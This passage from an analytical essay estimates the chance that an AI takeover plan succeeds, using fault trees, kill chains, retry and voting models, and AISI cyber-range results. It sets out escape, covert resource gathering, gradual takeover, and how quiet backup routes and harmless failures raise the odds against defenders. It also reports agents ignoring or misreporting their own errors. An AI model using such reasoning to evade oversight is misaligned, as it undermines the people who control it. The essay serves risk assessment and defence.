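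Postman's researchers went further and made their worlds fair, so that an agent can learn every requirement for a single subtask from the documentation or from a truthful error message. They ruled out hidden traps because these would reward reckless guessing over correctly judging that the task was blocked. A human defender would instead hide information, send false signals and change access controls after a break-in.

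Each new run also began from a clean start, and a failure cost nobody any money and gave nobody a reason to investigate. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent working with real systems cannot retry without consequences, because its actions have lasting effects.

These omissions matter because the sceptic's best reason for expecting low conditional success rates is that early success will alert people, who will then resist. An experiment without defenders can detect ways in which one success helps with the next, such as learning how a system works, but it can't detect the effect of resistance. In one of Postman's worlds, an agent that has completed nineteen subtasks faces the same server on the twentieth, and the server's error messages are still accurate.

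## Optional steps and alternative routes

The agents in Postman's tests could pass a chain of 20 subtasks without completing them all. A takeover plan may also contain steps that an AI can skip or replace. If so, multiplying the success rates of every step underestimates the AI's chance of success, even when the steps are independent.

### Plans drawn as trees

A list doesn't show which steps are optional, but a tree can. Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other hazardous systems draw fault trees, which put an outcome at the top and branch downwards into the events that could bring it about. The branches join at gates. At an AND gate the outcome needs every branch, and at an OR gate any one branch is enough. If the branches are independent and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

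AND: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula multiplies the failure rates because the outcome doesn't occur only if every branch fails. The chain model is a tree with a single AND gate. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out that an outcome that any one of several conditions can cause is at least as likely as the most likely of those conditions. Real disasters usually involve both kinds of gate. For example, a disaster might occur if two conditions hold together or if a third holds on its own.

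*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) presents a fault tree for a superintelligent AI that seizes control and causes a global catastrophe. AND gates near the top join six conditions, all of which must hold: superintelligence is possible, someone builds an AI that can improve itself, containment fails, people fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI does not adopt safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

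The lower levels of the model include alternatives. The self-improving AI could be a new design, a software copy of a human brain, or something nobody has thought of yet. Copying a brain requires scanning it, converting the scan into a digital model, and running the model. Preventing any one of the six conditions would prevent this kind of catastrophe, but preventing brain scanning would block only one way of building the AI.

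The tree has no probabilities, and in some places Barrett and Baum don't know which gate to draw. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into the AI before it improves itself, such as goals that stay fixed as it changes. Any one might be enough, or the AI might need all four, so they label the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing. The protection then fails about 6% of the time if one working measure is enough, and about 94% if the AI needs all four.

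Their account of containment is also ambiguous. They write that it fails if the limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. They then say that the AI gains its advantage if it becomes superintelligent *and* nobody contains it. If each failure had an independent 50% chance, the overall chance of failure would be 75% under the first wording and 25% under the second. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the probability of every step in a plan and still reach very different totals because they disagree about whether the steps are joined by "and" or "or".

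### Which phases a takeover needs

A phase is required if a takeover could not happen without it. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) describes a "classic" takeover whose phases can be tested this way. An AI becomes better than its programmers at designing AI and improves itself rapidly. It then escapes from its developers, secretly gathers resources, and attacks.

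The AI may not need to improve itself that far. Sotala argues that it needs only the "crucial capabilities" for taking power, such as social manipulation and cyberwarfare, and could be mediocre at everything else. How good it would have to be depends on the world's defences.

An AI may not need to escape confinement. Its owners could release it to make money, because they think it has a right to freedom, or because they trust it. Sotala also imagines an AI that officially only advises a company. If its advice had never been wrong, employees might be afraid to go against it, and the AI would in practice be in charge while still confined.

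Even the secret preparation and the attack are optional in some scenarios. In Sotala's "gradual takeover", companies and governments hand one function after another to AI systems because the systems do the work well, until the AIs make all the decisions. This handover becomes a takeover only if people want control back and can't get it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts an open takeover with a catastrophe that builds through many smaller, connected disruptions. Such a catastrophe can happen without an attack, but it need not leave an AI in control, so it doesn't show that a takeover can happen without one.

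Without the optional steps, the requirements for takeover are more abstract than in the classic story. In every version, the AI must be capable enough to hold power, get into a position to use that capability, and keep power when people try to take it back. Whether a step is required therefore depends on how broadly it is described. Escape, for example, is optional because it is only one way to get some of the freedom to act that a takeover requires. Showing that escape is very difficult rules out only that route, and a proponent who shows that escape is unnecessary still has to say how likely the other routes are.

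Removing a few ordinary steps raises the chance of success only modestly. If five of the 20 steps in the running example are unnecessary, the chance rises from 36% to 0.95^15, or 46%. Which steps are removed matters more than how many. If one of the 20 steps has only a 20% chance of success and the others have 95%, the plan succeeds 7.5% of the time. Dropping five of the easier steps raises that to about 10%, while dropping only the hard one raises it to 38%.

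### Backups for single steps and for whole plans

An AI that can't skip a step may have another way to do it. Suppose it has two methods for every step, each with an independent 95% chance of success. A step fails only if both methods fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. The chance of completing all 20 steps is then 0.9975^20, or about 95%.

The AI could instead prepare a second complete plan, with 20 steps of its own. Each plan has a 36% chance of success, so if the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59%. This requires as many extra steps as preparing a backup for each step in the original plan, but it is much less likely to succeed.

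| What the AI has prepared | Steps prepared | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One plan | 20 | 36% |
| Two complete plans | 40 | 59% |
| Three complete plans | 60 | 74% |
| One plan with a backup for every step | 40 | 95% |

Backups for single steps help more than complete backup plans because the AI can combine the parts that work. If one complete plan fails at step 3 and another at step 12, both plans fail, even though each step worked in at least one of them. With a backup for each step, the AI could switch methods at step 3 and carry on. A 20-step plan contains one failure on average, so it usually fails. With two methods for each step, both methods fail at the same step in only about one of every 20 attempts at the whole plan. Two methods per step also give the AI 2^20 complete routes, or more than a million. To reach a 95% chance of success without mixing methods, the AI would need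 seven independent plans, with 140 steps in total.

The 95% assumes that whichever method works, the AI can go on to the same next step. This is plausible for money, since most of what an AI could buy doesn't depend on how it got the money. It is less plausible when an early choice determines the whole plan. For example, an AI that a company has put in charge of its operations would struggle to switch to a plan that depends on nobody knowing it exists. Still, an AI could sometimes combine quite different approaches. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, identified four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage over humans and noted that they aren't mutually exclusive. An AI that had slowly acquired a lot of power could later find a way to make itself far more capable.

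A backup also helps less if the same problem can stop both methods, as when the engineers' main part and its spare share a power supply. Suppose that 1% of the time something, such as a new security rule, blocks both methods for a step, and that their other failures are independent. Each method still works 95% of the time on its own, but the plan's chance of success falls from 95% to 79%. How much a backup helps can therefore depend largely on rare events that affect both methods.

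### The argument that there are many routes

Sotala mainly argues in his chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that AI could lead to disaster in several ways, any one of which would be enough. He thinks discussing a single detailed scenario makes people overlook the others. It also invites the objection that the scenario depends on too many specific details, which he considers a fair criticism of any one scenario.

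His summary table lists nine sources of dangerous capability, including a rapid gain in intelligence, several AIs advancing together, and a gradual shift of power. It also lists nine ways for an AI to gain autonomy. Choosing one from each list gives 81 combinations, before considering whether one AI is involved or several.

The 81 combinations exaggerate how many independent chances an AI would have. They are built from only 18 branches, and one of these, social manipulation, appears in both lists, so an AI that is bad at manipulating people loses both a source of power and a way to escape. Each combination also leaves out everything the AI would have to do afterwards. In the LessWrong discussion of *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a commenter who admitted to having read only briefly complained that Sotala had left out many necessary conditions. If a branch stands for ten further steps, its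 chance of success is the product of the chances of those ten steps.

Sotala also counts disasters that fall short of takeover, caused by AIs with a "major strategic advantage", which could kill ten million people or more but not dominate the world. In one of his scenarios, several weak AIs rebel early because each expects a stronger rival to appear, and they do terrible damage before people contain them. In the bullseye essay's terms, those rebellions would be warning shots. There are more routes to a catastrophe than to lasting control, so an argument that many routes lead to catastrophe only partly supports the claim that many lead to lasting control.

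In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares makes a different argument for many routes. He puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI in our lifetimes above 90%, because he thinks humanity survives only if a long list of things goes right. He groups them under three headings: the state of the world has to allow someone to use AI to make things safe, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment well enough, and the organisation that builds the AI has to behave well under pressure. Because survival requires all of these (an AND gate), any one failure is enough for ruin (an OR gate).

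If humanity had an independent 50% chance of solving each of the three problems, it would survive 12.5% of the time. Soares anticipates the objection that he is committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and he agrees that the three are correlated, because a society competent enough to solve one is more likely to solve the others. He concludes that adding problems to the list can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be. If competence alone determined whether humanity solved all three, the 12.5% would become 50%. He remains pessimistic because he thinks humanity is unlikely to become that competent, citing governments' response to COVID as evidence. He also grants that the requirements partly substitute for one another, since a very good technical solution might make good coordination unnecessary.

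Soares's list explains how dangerous AI might come to exist, but it doesn't give several ways for that AI to win. A commenter called titotal objected that the post treats an early rogue AI's victory as nearly certain without stating this as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible, and pointed to how quickly AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players at Go. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), published by MIRI, the AI safety organisation where Soares works, does offer alternatives at this step. It argues that AI has many separate advantages over people in science and engineering, such as speed and mathematical ability, and that any one of them would be enough for AI to outperform people quickly.

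An AI could become a better scientist through either speed or mathematical ability. Having two routes makes it more likely that an AI would be capable enough, which is one requirement of every takeover. But neither route removes the need for factories, and having both does less to answer the sceptical essays' points about slow experiments and human resistance.

### Routes that succeed or fail together

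If three routes each have a 36% chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 74%. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 36%. If each tends to work when the others don't, it can be as high as 100%. In general, the chance that at least one route works lies between the success rate of the best route and the sum of all their success rates, with a maximum of 100%.

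Defenders may create the second pattern by accident. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, observes that measures against one bad scenario can make another worse. Governments could restrict powerful models to a few trusted organisations to reduce some risks, but this might also concentrate power. Giving more people access has the opposite effect. If closing one route to takeover opened another in this way, the chance that at least one route works would be higher than independence implies. For two routes that each have a 36% chance of working, it could rise from 59% to 72%.

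Shared competence, by contrast, reduces the benefit of extra routes. In the earlier example with two levels of ability, there is a 90% chance that the AI is highly capable, and a single 20-step route succeeds 81% of the time. If three such routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 99%. But the same AI attempts all three. A capable AI completes at least one of them more than 99.9% of the time, and a weak one almost never does. The overall chance is therefore 90%, and adding a hundred more routes would hardly change it.

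| | Independent steps and routes | Shared competence |
|---|---|---|
| One route | 36% | 81% |
| Three routes | 74% | 90% |

Correlation still makes takeover more likely in both rows, but it makes extra routes add much less. Two more routes add 38 percentage points when everything is independent and only nine when the AI's ability affects every step. So someone who argues that a capable AI would tend to pass all the steps can use the 81%, but can't then treat the routes as independent and claim 99%. A sceptic who says that extra routes don't help, because an AI that lacks the ability for one would lack it for all, has accepted the shared ability that raised a single route's chance of success from 36% to 81%.

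The sceptic has a better argument if all the routes pass through the same difficult stage. Suppose that three routes each contain 19 steps at 95% and one stage at 20%, such as building a weapon. Each route alone succeeds 7.5% of the time. If the routes were independent, at least one would succeed 21% of the time. But if all three depend on the same weapon, the chance is 15%, and adding more routes could not raise it above 20%. A bottleneck makes the routes fail together without making the other steps easier, so a sceptic can argue that a bottleneck exists without conceding that the steps within a route are correlated.

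For this argument to work, the sceptic has to show that every route includes the stage. A gradual takeover, for instance, doesn't need a secret weapons factory, though it does need people to keep handing over control and then fail to take it back, which may also be a bottleneck.

### What kill chains show about required steps

Computer security experts have had a similar dispute about attacks on company and government networks. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin proposed an "intrusion kill chain" for the defence company Lockheed Martin. The term comes from military doctrine, where a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Their version divides an intrusion into seven phases, from researching the target to carrying out the intruder's goal. They argued that an intruder must complete every phase, so blocking any one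 stops the attack. They therefore denied that attackers have an inherent advantage over defenders.

They also argued that repeated attempts can help the defender, because intruders reuse tools and equipment rather than bear the expense of creating new ones each time. In an illustrative campaign, an intruder tries three times in seven months. Defenders block the first attempt at the delivery phase and discover that the intruder planned to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. The second attempt uses a new delivery method that gets past those defences, but it relies on the same flaw, and other defences stop the attack. By the third attempt, the defenders have protection at several phases. The three attempts are not independent routes, because they share parts and the defenders learn something from each one about the next.

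An AI that pursued several takeover routes at once would run a similar risk. Suppose the extra activity makes people more suspicious and lowers the AI's success rate at each step from 95% to 90%. Each 20-step route then succeeds 12% of the time, and at least one of three independent routes succeeds 32% of the time, compared with 36% for a single route pursued quietly. In this example, three routes are better than one only if the success rate per step stays above about 90.6%. An AI could avoid some of this suspicion by keeping its other routes in reserve until the first one failed, provided that the failure didn't alert anyone.

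Paul Pols developed the Unified Kill Chain in his Leiden University thesis, *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*. In his later summary, *The Unified Kill Chain*, he reports from his case studies that attackers do not have to succeed at every phase in a fixed sequence. They sometimes bypass a phase, along with any defences the organisation has placed there.

A Microsoft guide to these models counts 18 stages in the one Pols developed. If every stage were required and had a 95% success rate, an attack would succeed 70% of the time under the seven-phase model and 40% of the time under Pols's. But describing an attack in more stages doesn't make it less likely to succeed. Many of the additional stages are optional, and only the success rates of required stages should be multiplied together.

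Other models allow for partial success. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) published a kill chain for online operations such as scams and election interference. In its model, breaking one link disrupts at least part of an operation, and breaking many can disrupt all of it. This model suits an operation with several parts, where losing a fake account may cut it off from one audience and leave the rest intact.

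Breaking into a network is a smaller task than taking over the world, so we can't use these intrusion models to work out how many phases of an AI takeover are optional. But they can help defenders decide where to look. Hutchins and colleagues wanted to detect attacks as early as possible, whereas Pols expects better results from layered defences that concentrate on the phases attackers use most often or can't avoid. In one well-known takeover scenario, the AI uses a weapons factory, but guarding the factory would do little if the AI had another route that didn't need it. A defence that could reliably switch off any AI that people no longer trusted would work against both the classic takeover and the gradual one.

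## Repeated attempts and failures of unequal consequence

An AI that has only one method for a step may be able to retry it after a failure. The chain model instead gives each step one try and treats every failure as the end of the takeover attempt. If most failures are harmless, an AI that often fails can still be likely to complete a long plan.

### Trying a step again

Suppose each try at a step has three possible outcomes. It succeeds with probability s, fails recoverably with probability h, or fails fatally with probability f, and these add up to one. After a recoverable failure, the AI tries again with the same chances. It succeeds on the first try with probability s, on the second with probability h × s, on the third with probability h² × s, and so on. With no limit on tries, its chance of eventually succeeding is

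s + hs + h²s + … = s / (1 − h) = s / (s + f)

If s is 70%, h is 29% and f is 1%, the AI eventually gets past the step 98.6% of the time. Its chance of completing 20 such steps is about 75%. If every failure were fatal, the chance would be 0.70^20, or 0.08%.

The recoverable failures cancel out of the formula, so only the ratio of fatal failures to successes matters. An AI that succeeds on one try in five and fails fatally on one in 500 completes a 20-step plan 82% of the time. An AI that succeeds on 95% of its tries, but whose failures are all fatal, completes the plan only 36% of the time. The next table keeps the 95% success rate and changes the share of failures that are fatal.

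| Share of failures that are fatal | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|
| All | 36% |
| Half | 59% |
| One in five | 81% |
| One in ten | 90% |

Someone who cites an AI's error rate as a reason to doubt that a takeover would succeed therefore also has to estimate how many of the errors would be fatal. Defenders can raise that number by investigating small incidents they might otherwise ignore. In the example with a 70% success rate, raising the fatal share of tries from 1% to 5% cuts the plan's chance of success from 75% to 25%, with no change in the AI's skill.

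Retries also take time. The AI that fails four tries in five needs about five tries per step, or 99 for the whole plan. If each try took a month, the plan would take more than eight years. Defenders could discover it at any point, so a fatal risk of only 0.2% per try would be hard to believe. The sceptical essays' point about slow experiments is partly an argument that f is high for physical work.

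A limit on tries also lowers the chance of success. With at most k tries, the AI gets past a step with probability s(1 − h^k)/(1 − h). The table uses the original values of 70%, 29% and 1%.

| Tries allowed per step | Chance of passing one step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 13% |
| 3 | 96.2% | 46% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 72% |
| Unlimited | 98.6% | 75% |

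Most of the benefit comes from the first few retries. An AI needs more than one chance on most steps to do far better than the chain model predicts, but it doesn't need unlimited patience or opportunities.

### Plans with only a few dangerous steps

Fatal risk probably varies widely from step to step. An AI that fails to make money from one business can start another, but one that openly tries and fails to disable a country's army may never get a second chance. Suppose that 18 of the 20 steps carry no fatal risk and allow unlimited tries, while the other two allow one try each, with a 95% chance of success. The plan then has about a 90% chance of success. Failures on the 18 safe steps don't reduce that figure, provided that the AI can eventually succeed at each of them.

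A sceptic can accept this and still expect the plan to fail. If the two dangerous steps each have a 60% chance of success, the plan succeeds 36% of the time, the same as the original chain of 20. The sceptic then has to justify two low probabilities instead of a long list of steps, and explain why failure at either of the two would be fatal. Open conflict with governments is the obvious candidate for such a step, since an AI can't easily hide a failed attack.

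### Retries that fail for the same reason

The formula assumes that a retry has the same chance of success as the first try, which is wrong if the AI failed because it lacks the necessary ability. Suppose 70% of AI systems can always do a certain step and 30% never can. A randomly chosen system has a 70% chance of succeeding on its first try, but if that try fails, all later tries will fail too. Each one still carries a risk of fatal failure, so a system that kept trying would eventually get caught.

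Tests of language models show that retries help much less than independence would imply. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit up to 999 answers to each task, although software stopped runs that kept repeating the same answer. On tasks from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, the models' success rate rose from roughly 24% on the first answer to roughly 50% when they were told after each answer whether it was correct. If each answer had an independent 24% chance of being correct, the success rate would have passed 50% after three answers and reached 94% after ten.

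The models also had to be told when an answer was wrong. Without that information, further answers added only nine points. On research-level mathematics problems, where the models got 50% to 60% right on the first answer, retries added 7.5 points with this information and 5.3 points without it. An AI attempting a takeover would often learn quickly that a step had failed, for example when a bank rejected a payment, but it might not learn for months that an official it had bribed was talking to the police.

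### Repeating the whole plan

An AI that survives a failed plan can try again, and a different AI may try if the first is destroyed. Three independent attempts, each with a 36% chance of success, give a 74% chance that at least one succeeds, the same as three independent routes, and this chance approaches certainty as the number of attempts grows.

But a failed attempt can warn people, as the bullseye essay argues. If each failure alerts defenders enough to halve the next attempt's chance of success, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 52% with three attempts and only about 56% with unlimited attempts. The table compares this with a slower response, in which the second attempt has half the original chance, the third a third, the fourth a quarter, and so on.

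| Number of attempts | Defences don't improve | Slower improvement | Each failure halves the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 74% | 54% | 52% |
| 10 | 99% | 69% | 56% |
| Endless | 100% | 100% | 56% |

The two kinds of improvement give almost the same result after three attempts, but they differ in the long run. If each failure halves the next attempt's chance of success, the chances of all future attempts add up to a finite number, so there is a good possibility that none ever succeeds. Under the slower response they add up to infinity and some attempt eventually succeeds, although the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is still only about 86%. The sceptic therefore has to show that people learn fast enough from failed attempts, and that they keep their defences in place during long periods when nothing happens.

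People might also respond to a failure by preventing further attempts, for example by shutting down every AI capable of making one. The formula for a single step then applies to whole attempts. If each attempt has a 36% chance of success and half of all failures lead to a permanent shutdown, the chance that an attempt eventually succeeds is 53%. If 90% of failures lead to a permanent shutdown, that chance falls to 38%, slightly above the 36% for a single attempt.

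The chance of success also depends on which AI makes the next attempt. In the shared-competence example, the chance that at least one of three attempts by the same AI succeeds is 90%, the same as for three routes. If three different AIs each make one attempt, and their abilities are independent, the chance is over 99%. For successive models from one company, it would fall somewhere in between, since they share much of their design and training.

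Early attempts by weak systems could help defenders. Suppose a reckless AI with a 5% chance of success tries first, and its failure halves a stronger AI's chance from 36% to 18%. The chance that either succeeds is then about 22%, compared with 36% if the weak AI had never tried. This supports the physicist's hope that failed rebellions would make the world safer, but only if the weaker systems act first and people recognise what happened.

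### How often AI agents correct their mistakes

An AI can't retry a step that it wrongly believes it has completed. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent AI systems. The earliest error whose effects lasted until the final failure typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run.

In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported that it had verified the gyms it was supposed to find.

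Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the problem came back in another form. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have made the same error again.

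These figures make agents look worse at recovery than they are, because the sample contains only failed runs. An agent that fixed its error would usually have gone on to succeed, so its run would not have been in the sample. The study also looked only for errors that lasted, which excludes repaired errors even within the failed runs. In 11 runs, human reviewers had blamed an earlier step than the study did, and most of those steps were real errors that the agents later repaired.

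The study has other limitations. An AI model, Claude, did the annotation, and no group of people repeated it to see whether they agreed. In one of the systems, a content filter stopped the agents in about half of the runs, and the surrounding software then produced an answer without them. In 92 of the runs, no action affected a shared or outside system, so the study can't show how well agents recover from mistakes with lasting consequences, the kind that would matter most in a takeover.

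An appendix to the paper contains a simple model of recovery. At any step, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. A clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. With q at 3% and b at 5%, raising r from zero to 25% increases the share of runs that survive 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%. Wang and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them.

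The same model can describe the 20-step plan, with q at 5% and b at 5%.

| Chance of repairing an error at each step (r) | Share of runs that are clean after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 25% | 75% |

A contaminated run eventually recovers with probability r/(r + b), which has the same form as s/(s + f). An agent that rarely repairs its errors does little better than the chain model predicts, even if none of those errors is immediately fatal. Researchers would need to track errors in successful runs as well as failed ones to choose a realistic value of r.

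### Removing errors by voting

Software can also catch errors that a single agent would miss. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly using a small language model that was far from the most capable available.

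For each move, MAKER asked the model the same question several times, each time in a fresh conversation that contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It accepted an answer once that answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is correct with probability p, the votes are independent, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, a lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

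p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If it makes a move only once that move leads by three votes, its chance is about 99.9%. In the running example, the same rule would raise the success rate at each step from 95% to 99.985%, and the chance of completing the plan from 36% to 99.7%.

The experiment depended on conditions that many stages of a takeover would not meet. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model a correct strategy, so it only had to carry it out. They also divided the task into tiny steps for which the right answer was much more likely than any wrong one. When a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, voting lowers the chance of success. If the model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its success rate to 23%. Under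 the same rule, the 20% chance of success that a sceptic might give one stage of a takeover would fall to 1.5%.

Voting also works only if different calls to the model make different mistakes. MAKER discarded answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, because these signs of confusion often accompanied errors that several calls shared. This removed many but not all of the shared errors, and one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle. A flaw from training could make the model give the same wrong answer every time.

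Finally, MAKER held each vote before making the move, so a wrong vote changed nothing in the puzzle. An AI planning a takeover could likewise use voting to check a calculation or a computer program. It could also vote on what to write to a general, but however many votes it held, it could not be certain how the general would react.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, resembles the 20-step plan more closely. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May,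 reported that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, these results would imply success rates of 96.3% and 98.4% per step. A gain of about two percentage points per step would then have doubled the number of completed attacks. But ten runs are too few to measure either rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is 7% to 65%, or 92% to 98.7% per step. The interval for 6 successes in 10 covers most of the same 7% to 65% range, so some or all of the improvement could be luck.

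The chain model also predicts where unsuccessful runs stop. At 96.3% per step, they would complete about 12 steps on average. In April the AI model averaged 22 steps over all ten runs, so its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18. Harder later steps would explain the difference, but with only seven runs it could also be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps without finishing a run. If the risk were equal at every step, a model that averaged 16 would be expected to finish about two runs in ten, though it would finish none of the ten about 9% of the time.

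AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives another example, in which GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that the cause could be either a lack of skill at a particular step or an inability to keep planning and acting over a long task. The first would resemble the sceptics' difficult stage, while the second would fit a risk that builds up as a run goes on.

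The 96.3% measures how often a model eventually got past a step, not how often each try succeeded. Models could keep working until they had used 100 million tokens, and a failed action used up only part of that allowance. According to McFadyen and colleagues, who reused the results, the models learned whether they had completed the task but received no signals about partial progress. A model might have failed several times at many steps before getting past them. In the terms of the retry model, h could have been large while f was close to zero.

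Fatal failures were almost impossible because, as AISI notes, the test had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. If defenders had had an independent 5% chance of ending the attack at each step, a 60% success rate would have fallen to about 12%. With a 1% chance per step, it would have fallen to about 43%. No published result from this test shows which figure is more realistic.

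Newer models have made the 32-step test less informative. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete it by the summer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a harder test with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the harder test.

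Small independent risks at many steps would usually give a mixture of successes and failures. A model needs a success rate of 94% per run, or about 99.7% per step on a 20-step plan, to have a 50% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12. The sharp division between models looks more like the shared-competence example, in which a system either has the necessary ability or doesn't. Retries may have sharpened the division further, since they gave capable models many chances to correct their mistakes but did little for incapable ones.

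The harder test still had no security team. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network ran automated protection software, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. The deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that a model could evade a capable security team.

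Even if defenders stopped most attacks, a criminal using such a model could move on to another company. If each attack had an independent 12% chance of success, at least one of ten attacks on different networks would succeed about 72% of the time. Each attempt would also be cheap, since Help Net Security reports a median cost of $168 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run. An AI trying to take over the world would have fewer new targets. Many of its small failures could go unnoticed, but if governments recognised a failed attempt to seize power, the AI would face the same governments again, and they would be expecting another attempt.
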